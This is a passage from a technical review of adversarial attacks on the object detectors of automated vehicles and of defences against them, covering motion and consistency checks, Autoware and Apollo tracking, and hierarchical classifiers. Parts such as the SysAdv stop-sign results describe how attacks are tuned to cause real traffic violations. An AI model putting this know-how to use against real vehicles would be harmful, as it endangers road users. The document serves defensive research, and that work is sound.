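| BDD100K, ordinary attack, 60 × 60 patch | 92.9% | 100% |
| BDD100K, adaptive attack, 60 × 60 patch | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| BDD100K, adaptive attack, anywhere but the sky | 88.1% | 42.4% |
| Carla with speeds, adaptive attack, 60 × 60 patch | 88.8% | 99.4% |
| Carla with speeds, adaptive attack over a large area | 90.7% | 96.9% |
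| Carla, 60 × 60 patch, attacker also falsifies both speeds | 90.9% | 72.7% |

False alarms occurred on about 5% of clean objects in BDD100K and 8% in Carla. The speeds help because a tall, narrow box could be a pedestrian when the vehicle is stationary, but could hardly be one when the vehicle is following it at 50 km/h.

The researchers also mounted a 40-inch screen on a truck and drove behind it, extending the stationary tests by Hoory and colleagues. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks made with the screen or a projector. Both misses occurred when the vehicles were moving at about 2 mph, a normal walking speed.

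Every optimised patch in these tests turned a car or truck into a person, which is a cross-group error. Whether PercepGuard can tell a car from a truck depends on the version. The BDD100K version has separate classes for bike, bus, car, pedestrian and truck, so it can raise an alarm when the detector's label is "truck" and the motion looks like a car's. But its 95% accuracy on clean objects covers all five classes together, so it doesn't show how well this version separates buses, cars and trucks. The Carla version, which produced the strongest results against adaptive attacks, has only vehicle, pedestrian and traffic sign classes, so it can't detect a car labelled as a truck.

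Man and colleagues justify coarse classes by arguing that cars, buses and trucks behave similarly. If so, a motion check has little basis for telling them apart. Developers also have a reason to merge these classes, since otherwise every unattacked truck that moves like a car would cause a false alarm.

PercepGuard performed worse in later tests. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 sequences in which YOLOv3 labelled a car as a pedestrian, and measured an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested PercepGuard against an attack on systems that track a single target. PercepGuard detected the ordinary version of the attack well, but detected only 2.8% of cases when the attack also kept the boxes consistent over time. That is below the 5% false-alarm rate in the original driving tests.

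Some attacks leave object labels correct, so a motion check that looks for wrong labels can miss them. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts bounding boxes slightly to corrupt the vehicle's forecast of where another car will go. PercepGuard, a motion check, flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a successor to PercepGuard, checks whether an object's parts fit its label. It reports that adaptive attacks need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. Checking parts could in principle reveal a car labelled as a truck, since a car has no cargo bed, but cars and trucks share many other parts.

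### Do two models agree?

A different kind of check runs a second model on the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object instead of boxing it. A detection counts as consistent if both models find an object in the same place and give it the same label. If the detector reports D objects, the segmentation model reports S, and M of them match, the score for the image is

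C = 2M / (D + S)

which is a simpler way of writing their harmonic mean. An image with a low score is probably an attacked one.

They tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 images from BDD100K, using 40 steps of PGD with a bound of 16/255. When the attack targeted one model of the pair, the AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures. The attack transferred from the targeted model to the other but caused different errors in each.

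The adaptive attack targeted both models and added a term that rewards similar outputs. The table gives results for one pair.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| on the detector | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| on both models | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| on both, rewarding similar outputs | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

Even with the greatest weight on similar outputs, the AUC was 0.95. But these attacks aim to cause any error and can fill an image with false objects, which makes disagreement easy to find. An attacker could instead aim for the same output from both models, such as the original boxes with every car labelled "truck". If the attack worked on both, C would stay near its clean value.

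Because the labels must match exactly, this check treats a car labelled as a truck the same as a car labelled as a person. However, C describes the whole image, so it can miss a single changed label. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects and an attack changes one label in one model's output. C falls from 1 to 0.95, which is still above the clean average of 0.91. If the attack relabels 12 cars, C falls to 0.40. The score therefore detects attacks on every vehicle in view better than attacks on a single one. Checking each object separately would be more sensitive, but it would probably cause more false alarms on clean images, especially between classes as similar as car and truck.

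### Which errors get past the checks?

Within-group errors look mild and are hard for these checks to detect because the classes are similar. A truck shares a car's parent label, surroundings and much of its motion, and a vehicle uses many of the same properties to decide how to behave around either one. Yin and colleagues argued that the error their check missed, a bus labelled as a car, is unlikely to cause a collision. This argument fails where a system treats the two classes differently, as in the traffic systems with bus priority that Shapira and colleagues had in mind.

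If the label makes no such difference, a check that misses only within-group errors still limits the attacker to those less harmful errors. The invented 100-frame example from the second section shows how this would affect the scores. In that example, an attack left 30 cars correctly labelled and changed the other 70. Suppose the vehicle now runs a context check and a motion check together.

| Result of the attack | Frames | Flagged | Not flagged |
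|---|---|---|---|
| truck or bus | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| boat | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| person | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| no detection | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| total | 70 | 26 | 44 |

The checks flag only 37% of the successful attacks, but they flag 23 of the 25 cars that received a label outside the group of car, bus and truck. The group success rate falls from 45% to 20% when only unflagged frames count. A test that used only cars labelled as people would have given a detection rate of 93%, so a single detection rate can be misleading because it depends on which wrong labels the test includes.

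In 18 of the 20 unflagged frames that still count as group successes, the detector misses a car. A missed car can be far more dangerous than a mislabelled one, and it is hard to detect because it leaves no label to compare and no track to follow. Man and colleagues acknowledge that PercepGuard can't detect removed objects, and suggest comparing the camera with a second sensor such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

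## Which label errors change what an automated vehicle does?

A detector's label passes through tracking, motion prediction and planning before it can affect the brakes, and each stage uses it differently. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, a car labelled as a truck usually keeps its track and predicted path, while a car labelled as a person can lose both. Failing to detect a car is dangerous if the failure lasts long enough and no other sensor detects the car. Some confusions between vehicle classes also matter, mainly where a bus differs from a car in size, shape or legal status.

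### From the sensors to the planner

Autoware and Baidu's Apollo both publish their code. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0. Detectors find objects and give each one a position, a shape and a class. A tracker links each object's detections over time, gives the object an ID and estimates its velocity. A predictor forecasts the object's path, and the planner decides how to drive around it.

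The default setup detects objects with lidar. One network finds objects among the laser points, and a separate routine groups nearby points into clusters. The setup uses cameras only to read traffic lights, so a patch that fools a camera detector would not change any vehicle's label.

Other setups do use camera labels. In one, each lidar cluster takes the class of the camera box it falls into, so if the camera detector mislabels a car, the car's correct laser points get the wrong label too. The lidar network still sends the tracker its own label for the car on a separate channel, which provides a second label to compare that a camera-only setup lacks.

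The planner also receives all the unlabeled lidar points that don't belong to the ground. According to Autoware's *Perception*, these include obstacles that the vehicle must avoid or stop in front of. A car that no detector has found can therefore still block the planned path if the laser hits it. But the points have no ID, velocity or predicted path, so they help less with a car that is about to pull out.

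Apollo has similar safeguards. Its *3D Obstacle Perception* describes separate lidar and radar stages and a fusion stage that combines their results. A map filter also removes lidar points outside the drivable area.

### Which labels can share a track?

The tracker has to decide whether a new detection belongs to an object it already follows. The settings in Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, in a version from February 2026, include a table of which labels it can match. Read in Autoware's usual label order, the table contains three sets:

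- car, truck, bus and trailer
- motorcycle, bicycle and pedestrian
- unknown, which matches only itself

A detection labelled truck can update a car's track, but one labelled person or unknown can't. The groups of labels that can update the same track differ from COCO's supercategories, which put bicycles and motorcycles with cars.

The label match is the first test. Other tables limit the object's area as seen from above, and these limits appear to depend on the new detection's label.

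| New label | Smallest area | Largest area |
|---|---|---|
| car | 3.6 m² | 12.1 m² |
| truck | 6 m² | 36 m² |
| bus | 10 m² | 60 m² |

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 m². It passes Autoware's size test if the detector labels it a truck but fails if the detector labels it a bus, even though car and bus are in the same set. A bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers 30 m², so it fails when labelled as a car. It could pass only if the detector also shrank the box to the size of a car. Yin and colleagues considered a bus labelled as a car unlikely to cause a collision, but in Autoware a detection that failed the size test would not update the bus's track.

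Autoware's tracker runs a motion model for cars and another for large vehicles on the same object at the same time, because the two are hard to tell apart. By default, the tracker keeps a track for up to one second if no detection matches it.

### When two sensors disagree

Apollo merges the vehicle labels more completely. In the older 5.5 release, the code that combines labels has one hypothesis for all vehicles and separate ones for pedestrians, bicycles, other movable objects and other unmovable objects. Apollo's messages can also include a finer subtype, such as car, van, truck or bus. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* similarly lists car, truck and bus under a common vehicle base class.

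The Apollo code takes its name from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence in which a sensor can assign some of its belief to "unknown". For two sensors with beliefs m₁ and m₂, the combined belief in a set of classes A is

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is A

where K is the total weight of contradictory pairs, such as vehicle from one sensor and pedestrian from the other.

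In an invented example, lidar assigns 0.7 to vehicle and 0.3 to unknown. An attack makes the camera assign 0.6 to pedestrian and 0.4 to unknown. K is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the combined beliefs are:

| Class | Before dividing by 0.58 | Combined belief |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.48 |
| pedestrian | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.31 |
| unknown | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.21 |

The object is still classified as a vehicle, though with less certainty than from lidar alone. To change the result to pedestrian, the attack would have to push the camera's belief in a pedestrian above 0.7. If the camera instead labels the car a truck with a belief of 0.6, the wrong label raises the combined belief in a vehicle to 0.88, because this stage has no separate hypotheses for car and truck and counts both as vehicles.

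### How the label affects the predicted path

An older version of Autoware's *map_based_prediction* uses an object's label to predict its path. It predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow their lane, and that people and motorcycles will continue in a straight line, except near a crosswalk. The predicted speed is constant for all objects. Labelling a car as a truck therefore doesn't change its predicted path, but labelling it as a person can.

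The difference is large on a bend. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s around a curve with a radius of 100 metres. In three seconds it covers 30 metres and ends up 4.5 metres to the side of a straight-line path. A lane is typically about 3.5 metres wide, so if the car is mislabelled as a person and the predictor extends its path in a straight line, the predicted path leaves the lane.

Autoware also supports a learned predictor called SIMPL, which is more sensitive to errors within the vehicle group. Autoware converts the label car to "vehicle", and converts truck, bus and trailer to "large vehicle". Labelling a car as a truck therefore changes the network's input, but labelling a truck as a bus doesn't. The effect on the predicted path would have to be measured. With the default settings, SIMPL publishes no prediction for an object labelled unknown.

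The planner also uses labels. The module described in Autoware's *Crosswalk* can yield to pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects whose predicted path enters the area around a crosswalk. A car labelled as a person could make the vehicle stop there for no reason. The documentation warns that, even without an attack, the vehicle may stop suddenly if the system mistakes a tree or pole for a pedestrian, or loses track of a real pedestrian and assigns them a new ID.

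The opposite error, labelling a pedestrian as a car, is more worrying because the vehicle no longer treats the person as someone to yield to at the crosswalk. However, its planner would still receive lidar points from the person's body.

### Three errors on the same car

In a hypothetical scene, an automated vehicle follows a car around the same bend, 20 metres behind it, with both moving at 10 m/s. The automated vehicle runs Autoware using only cameras, and an attack affects every frame from this point on.

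| Stage | Car labelled truck | Car labelled person | Car not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | same track, if size and position fit | old track ends within about 1 s, and a pedestrian track can start | old track ends within about 1 s |
| Rule-based prediction | follows the lane | goes straight, off the bend | none after the track ends |
| SIMPL | large vehicle instead of vehicle | pedestrian | none after the track ends |
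| Crosswalk module | no yielding | may yield | no yielding |

The truck label has the least effect. With the person label, an object remains in front of the vehicle, so the planner may still brake for it, but the object's predicted path is wrong. In the last column, no object remains after one second.

How much a missed detection matters depends on what the car ahead does next. If the car keeps moving at 10 m/s, the automated vehicle stays 20 metres behind without detecting it. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² just as the detector loses it, it stops after 8.3 metres, 28.3 metres ahead of where the vehicle was at that moment. The vehicle also needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 20 metres, or two seconds, to avoid hitting the car.

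The saved track helps only a little. If the tracker assumes a constant speed, after one second it places the car three metres too far ahead, so the vehicle can overestimate its room to brake. If the detector finds the car again, a tracker that needs four frames to confirm an object takes another 0.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. The longest detection gap possible without a collision is then about 1.8 seconds, ignoring brake delay.

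With lidar added, the car would appear among the obstacle points in all three cases, and the lidar network could maintain the original track.

### How many frames does an attack have to remove?

Attack papers usually report the share of frames in which the detector misses an object, but a vehicle can miss the object in many frames and still stop in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, modelled this with a tracker that confirms an object after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. They took these thresholds from Apollo (4 detections, 6 misses) and from Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of Autoware (3 detections, 5 misses). According to a newer version of the tracker documentation, from November 2024, Autoware also required three measurements before treating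 a car, truck or bus track as confident.

A vehicle moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v² / (2a). The table uses the two braking rates that Wang and colleagues tested and a frame rate of 20 frames per second.

| Speed | Braking at 6.0 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Distance in 4 frames | Distance in 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 18.4 m | 2.2 m | 3.4 m |
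| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 26.4 m | 2.7 m | 4.0 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 36.0 m | 3.1 m | 4.7 m |

At 35 mph, a vehicle that brakes hard must confirm a stationary object by the time it is 20.4 metres away. Confirmation takes four detections, so the first must come at about 23.5 metres or earlier. After confirmation, an attack must cause six misses in a row to remove the object from the tracker.

If the detector misses an object in each frame independently with a probability of 60%, the chance that it misses the object in all of six frames is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The chance rises to 53% if the probability per frame is 90%, and to 89% if it is 98%. An attack that succeeds in most frames may therefore have little effect on the vehicle.

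In practice, misses aren't independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. An attack that makes the detector miss an object in 60% of frames would cause the tracker to drop the track if the misses were consecutive, but might never do so if they were scattered over the approach. The longest run of misses before the braking point is therefore more informative than the average miss rate.

### Stop signs and pedestrians in a full driving system

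Wang and colleagues tested whether well-known attacks on stop signs would make a vehicle run the sign. They printed full-size signs with the attack patterns and filmed them from a roadside lane, at distances from 45 to 4 metres. For each stretch of road, they measured how often the detector found the sign. They then ran a simulated vehicle with a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers, and randomly removed detections to match the measured rates.

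Five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the strongest hid it in 71%. None caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks worked best far from the sign and failed closer to it, so the tracker had confirmed the sign before the vehicle reached its braking distance.

Their own method, SysAdv, concentrates on the distances where a missed detection can still change the outcome. It also corrects how often an attack practises on each sign size. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a size of

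s = L · f / D

where f is the camera's focal length. A vehicle at constant speed records the same number of frames on every metre of road, so the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². A sign appears at 20 pixels in four times as many frames as at 40. Earlier attacks trained on all sizes equally.

The table shows how often the simulated vehicle ran the stop sign.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
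|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% required an extra term that made the pattern smoother. On YOLOv5, SysAdv raised the share of missed frames from 41% to 62%, but violations rose much more, which suggests that where along the road an attack works matters more than how often it works.

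The older attacks' zero violation rates also depend on how hard the vehicle brakes. In a further test at 35 mph, with braking at 3.4 m/s², the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. At 6.0 m/s², it caused none. Braking distance helps explain the difference. A vehicle that brakes gently has to start about 36 metres from the sign, where the attack hid the sign in nearly every frame, while one that brakes hard can start at about 20 metres, where the attack rarely hid it.

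In pedestrian tests, a patterned T-shirt from earlier work led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. On YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the rate rose from 0% to 70%. The stop-sign result therefore doesn't prove that physical attacks in general have no effect on driving.

These experiments used a camera-based pipeline without lidar and detectors from before 2023. They also sampled misses at random, independently in each frame, which probably understates the effect of attacks that cause long gaps in detection. The study included no attacks on cars and no wrong labels, so measuring a comparable violation rate for car-to-truck or car-to-person errors would need a new experiment. *AdROD* continues this line of testing with simulated drives towards stop signs with adversarial patches.

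### A wrong traffic light on a real vehicle

In the most direct test on a moving vehicle, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025, *Fool the Stoplight*) placed printed patches under traffic lights to make a YOLOv8 detector label red lights as green. If "traffic light" is the class group, this is a within-group error, yet it could lead a vehicle to drive through a red light.

The research vehicle, a modified Audi Q5, drove itself through a closed test area in Karlsruhe. Its software combined two camera streams with earlier frames and a detailed map, which made several attacks ineffective. The system rejected false traffic lights at places where the map had none, and treated the state of a vanished light as unknown. At junctions with several relevant lights, the correct reading of an unattacked light overrode the wrong one.

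With only one light, the patch sometimes worked. At medium distances, the software classified red as green and the vehicle continued without slowing down. Closer than seven metres, the software sometimes recovered the correct state, and the vehicle alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Within two metres, the software consistently detected red, but the vehicle stopped too late, past the stop line and inside the junction.

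The most effective version of the patch measured 80 by 80 centimetres. The patch failed to change the label under a bright, clear sky and worked inconsistently under clouds. Pavlitska and colleagues do not report a success rate for these drives, but conclude that deceiving the whole system is much harder than deceiving one network. The oscillation near the light still matters because a label that keeps changing can cause worse driving than one that is consistently wrong.

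### How much protection does lidar give?

A printed pattern has little effect on the shape that lidar measures, so lidar is a strong safeguard against the patches and camouflage described so far. An attacker who changes an object's shape can affect both camera and lidar. Cao, Wang and colleagues (*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, 2021) optimised the shape of objects such as a traffic cone so that both the camera and lidar networks missed them. In simulation, a vehicle running the Apollo driving software drove into the object.

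After such an attack, Autoware can still send the object's laser points to the planner without a label, unless the ground filter removes them. The lidar attack in the previous section avoids this problem because it isn't meant to hide the car.

### Accidents and recalls without an attacker

Three well-known cases show how vehicles respond to changing labels and to unusual members of the vehicle group. None of them was an attack.

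In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to recognise that she was crossing. The NTSB gave the safety operator's inattention as the probable cause, and the mislabelling was one of several software failures.

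A cross-group error can do more harm than you would expect from a single wrong label, because it can end the object's track. In Autoware's table, a track could continue through a change between bicycle and pedestrian, but not through one between vehicle and bicycle.

An automated vehicle can label an object correctly and still mispredict its motion. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which bends in the middle. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles the following month. According to the company, the car had recognised the bus, but predicted the motion of its rear section from the front section, which it could no longer see. A system that treats every bus as a rigid vehicle, or as a large car, would not distinguish articulated buses from rigid ones, as this prediction required.

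Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, so a car that treats it as an ordinary bus or truck may pass children who are crossing. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo vehicle drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles that December, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation of similar incidents in Austin, Texas.

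The recall concerned how the vehicles behaved around stopped school buses, but that doesn't establish that a detector mislabelled the buses. A vehicle can recognise a school bus and still misread its lights or choose the wrong action. But an attack that changed "school bus" to "truck" would remove information the vehicle needs to choose the correct action. The attack would still count as a failure under a group success rate that puts all road vehicles in one group.

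## Do defences that use class structure help?

Class structure has helped in some tests, but nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. Splitting one classifier into a coarse network and several fine ones raised the share of attacked images placed in the right group by up to 11 percentage points, but the gain almost disappeared on CIFAR-100. The closest defences for detectors balance classes or protect objectness, but don't use information about which classes are related. Each of these results is convincing only if the attacker knew about the defence and could design the attack around it.

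### One coarse classifier and several fine ones

In their 2021 study of CIFAR classifiers, Ma and colleagues proposed a hierarchical network called HAR. A coarse classifier predicts the group, and each group has its own fine classifier that predicts the class within it. They train every classifier separately with adversarial training. To get the final probability of a class, the network multiplies two numbers:

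P(class) = P(group) × P(class, given the group)

For the made-up car box from earlier sections, the coarse classifier would give vehicle 0.96, and the fine vehicle classifier would give car 0.73, truck 0.21 and bus 0.06. Multiplying each fine score by 0.96 gives the same 0.70, 0.20 and 0.06 as before.

They tested the network with their attack that tries each outside label in turn, giving the attack access to all the weights and a perturbation bound of 8/255. In the table, "clean" is the share of unattacked images with the exact label right, and "attacked" is the share on which every attempt to reach an outside label failed. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

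| Dataset and training | Single network, clean | HAR, clean | Single network, attacked | HAR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 84.3% | 79.8% | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.7% | 77.8% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, PGD | 62.0% | 57.5% | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, TRADES | 59.3% | 55.4% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 58.6% | 48.5% | 24.0% | 24.4% |
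| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.1% | 46.6% | 28.8% | 28.9% |

The gains on the full CIFAR-100 are too small to be meaningful. Ma and colleagues ran that attack on 1,000 images, so gains of 0.4 and 0.1 points amount to four images and one image. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points and used about four times as many parameters, with roughly 103 million across 21 small networks compared with 25.6 million in the single network.

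The largest gains came on the 25-class subset, whose five groups (fish, vehicles, people, trees and insects) look very different from one another. The full dataset's twenty groups are less distinct, with two groups of vehicles and several of mammals. A road detector's groups, such as vehicles, people and signs, are more like those in the subset, so the subset result is somewhat encouraging. However, the subset's images are only 32 pixels wide and each shows a single object.

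Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from the change of network rather than the hierarchy. The single network in the table is a ResNet34, while HAR consists of smaller ResNet10s. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues trained one ResNet10 on all ten classes with PGD, and it resisted the attack on 77.4% of images. If the settings were otherwise the same, changing the network accounts for 5.4 of the 7.5 points and the hierarchy for about 2.

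They also attacked the coarse classifier alone. With PGD training on CIFAR-100, that attack left 30.0% of images in their group, compared with 24.4% for the attack on the whole network. The fine classifiers can contribute to cross-group errors because their scores are multiplied by the group scores. Suppose an attack lowers the vehicle group's score to 0.5 and raises the score of person, the only class in its group, to 0.3. If the fine vehicle classifier now gives car 0.4, truck 0.3 and bus 0.3, the best vehicle score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This is below person's 0.3, so the network outputs "person" even though its coarse classifier still scores vehicle higher.

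Without adversarial training, the order reversed. The attack on the coarse classifier left 0% of images in their group, and the attack on the whole network left 3.3%. Neither attack is always stronger, so an attacker who tried both on every image could do better than with either attack alone.

### Two training methods that failed a stronger attack

Keeping one network and changing how it trains is a way to use groups that takes less compute. Ma and colleagues tried adding a loss term that penalises probability placed outside the correct group. They also tried training on attacks aimed at random labels outside the group. The table gives the share of images that stayed in the right group.

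| Dataset and training | Ordinary untargeted attack | Attack on the group |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual loss | 84.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, loss with a group term | 87.4% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted training attacks | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100, training attacks towards outside labels | 41.3% | 22.1% |

Both changes appeared to improve the network against an ordinary attack but made it worse against an attack aimed at the group. The drop from 77.4% to 22.3% is the most important number here for anyone designing a defence around class groups. Once an untargeted attack has changed the exact label, it may not push the prediction out of the group, so a good result against it is little evidence that the network resists cross-group errors.

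### What may the attacker attack?

In HAR, every fine classifier contributes to the answer. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter design. A root classifier picks the group and passes the image only to that group's classifier, so an image the root classifies as "vehicle" can't be labelled "person".

They took the groups from the data instead of a dictionary. For CIFAR-10, they split the classes into living and non-living things, based on the mistakes of an adversarially trained network. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they clustered a network's internal features and obtained one group with 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 and another with 1, 4, 7 and 9. They then adversarially trained the root classifier and both classifiers below it.

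The main attack could target every part. It first attacked the root to make it choose the wrong group, and if that failed, it attacked the classifier below. A restricted version could attack only the part whose failure did the most damage. The figures are the share of images given the correct exact label.

| Dataset | Single network, attacked | Hierarchy, all parts attacked | Hierarchy, one part attacked |
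|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.77% | 45.46% | 59.11% |
| MNIST | 87.13% | 84.72% | 90.42% |

Against the full attack, the hierarchy gained 6.69 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 2.41 on MNIST. Against the restricted attack, it would have gained about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on MNIST, so whether it helps on MNIST depends on which parts of the hierarchy the attacker can target. Only the full attack is a fair test, because an attacker who has the weights has no reason to leave the root out of the attack.

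The size of the CIFAR-10 gain also depends on the baseline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained their own, but a published single network scored well above it, at 44.72%, and the hierarchy beat that network by only 0.74 points.

Their analysis explains why a hierarchy can either help or hurt. An attacker has to fool only one part of it, so its guaranteed protection is no greater than that of its weakest part. But each lower classifier chooses among fewer labels, and removing labels can only widen the gap between the best label and the runner-up.

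For a group of related classes, that second effect may be small. In the car box, car leads truck by 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. With only car, truck and bus as classes, the lead is 0.73 − 0.21 = 0.52, because truck, the closest rival, is still included. With car, person and "other" instead, the lead would be 0.92. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that smaller sets of CIFAR-10 labels gave more protection on average, but they averaged over every possible set of each size, including many that separate a class from its closest rivals.

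The hierarchy seems better suited to preventing cross-group errors, which these exact-label scores don't measure. Under attack, the root classifier for CIFAR-10 still assigned 84.25% of images to the right group. If that rate holds on the full test, the root's errors account for about 16 percentage points of the lost accuracy, and errors within the chosen group account for about 39.

For road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed using lidar at the root of the class hierarchy to identify a sign's shape. An attacker who changes only the camera image then can't make the system mistake an octagonal stop sign for a round speed-limit sign. A vehicle detector could likewise separate buses from cars by size, as Autoware's tracker already does to some extent. This protection works only if the attacker can't affect the lidar.

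### Certifying "vehicle" when "car" is too close to call

The results so far show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's output, so it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured certificates with randomized smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label's share is at least p₁ and the runner-up's share is at most p₂, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

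R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can change the answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve.

Suppose a model classifies copies of one car picture with added noise (σ = 0.25), and labels 45% of the copies car, 40% truck, 10% bus and 5% person.

| Claim | Share | Runner-up | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| the label is car | 45% | truck, 40% | 0.016 |
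| the label is in the vehicle group | 95% | person, 5% | 0.41 |

The radius for the group is about 26 times as large as the radius for car. In practice, a method that certifies only exact labels couldn't certify even that small radius for car. With 1,000 noisy copies, each of the two larger shares is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the sample can't establish that car is ahead of truck, and the method would have to give no answer.

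When hierarchical certification can't certify a label such as "car", it moves up the class tree and tries "vehicle", giving no answer only if that fails too. In a segmentation model, the procedure would run separately on each pixel. Pixels in the middle of a car might keep the exact label, while those where a car overlaps a truck might get only "vehicle". The method has to use different noisy copies of the image for choosing the level and for the proof, because otherwise it would be testing the label on the same data it used to choose it.

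A group certificate is the counterpart of the group success rate because it rules out errors between groups but allows errors within them. A high certified share can be misleading, since merging labels can only raise the share of pixels that pass. In a tree with "object" at the top, every pixel would be certified at that level, but the planner would gain no useful information. The share certified at each level is therefore more useful than a single total.

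Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because the proof also has to cover box positions, the matching of boxes by overlap, and non-maximum suppression. Lébé and colleagues describe certified defences for detectors as at an early stage. Randomized smoothing in this form also guarantees robustness only to perturbations of small Euclidean length, so it wouldn't cover most visible patches.

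### Learning the coarse classes first

Class groups can also determine the order in which a network learns. Jeanneret and colleagues call their version of this approach CHAT. They tested it on iNaturalist-H, which contains photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. The levels above species have 3, 4, 9, 34, 57 and 72 nodes.

Training starts with the few coarse classes near the top of the class hierarchy. The network trains on attacked images at each level before moving down to the next. Every child class then starts with a copy of its parent's weights, and training continues with the finer labels. The species stage takes up the last 65% of the training steps.

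Jeanneret and colleagues report that, on average across their tree-based attacks, CHAT raised accuracy under attack by 1.85 percentage points and lowered the average hierarchical distance of mistakes by 0.17. The table shows individual results for a 50-step PGD attack on the validation images.

| Bound and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average distance of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
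| 4/255, ordinary | 31.4% | 12.3% | 3.20 |
| 4/255, coarse to fine | 32.8% | 13.4% | 3.06 |
| 8/255, ordinary | 19.7% | 4.3% | 3.71 |
| 8/255, coarse to fine | 23.3% | 6.1% | 3.49 |

These gains are small, and the model remains easy to fool. At the larger bound, the attack still changes or exploits the label of about 94% of images. A fall of 0.17 in the average distance is equivalent to one mistake in six landing one level closer to the true species.

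The gains came with higher clean accuracy, whereas HAR lowered it. The number of mistakes and their average distance both fell, so the lower average doesn't come from adding mild mistakes, the problem that Karthik and colleagues found in other hierarchy-aware classifiers. At the 8/255 bound, the average distance over all images, counting correct answers as zero, fell from 3.55 to 3.28.

A second experiment kept the training settings fixed and changed one thing at a time. Ordinary training gave 11.1% accuracy under attack. Training on coarse classes before fine ones gave 11.9% without copying weights between stages and 12.2% with copying, so most of the benefit comes from the order. The schedule also matters, since giving every stage the same number of steps resulted in 10.5% accuracy under attack, lower than with no coarse stages.

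CHAT produces an ordinary classifier with no extra component to bypass. An attacker who has the weights therefore knows everything about the defence, and Jeanneret and colleagues tested it under that condition. They also combined AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with their node-based loss. At the 8/255 bound, accuracy was 7.1% with CHAT and 5.0% without it.

### Balancing classes in a detector

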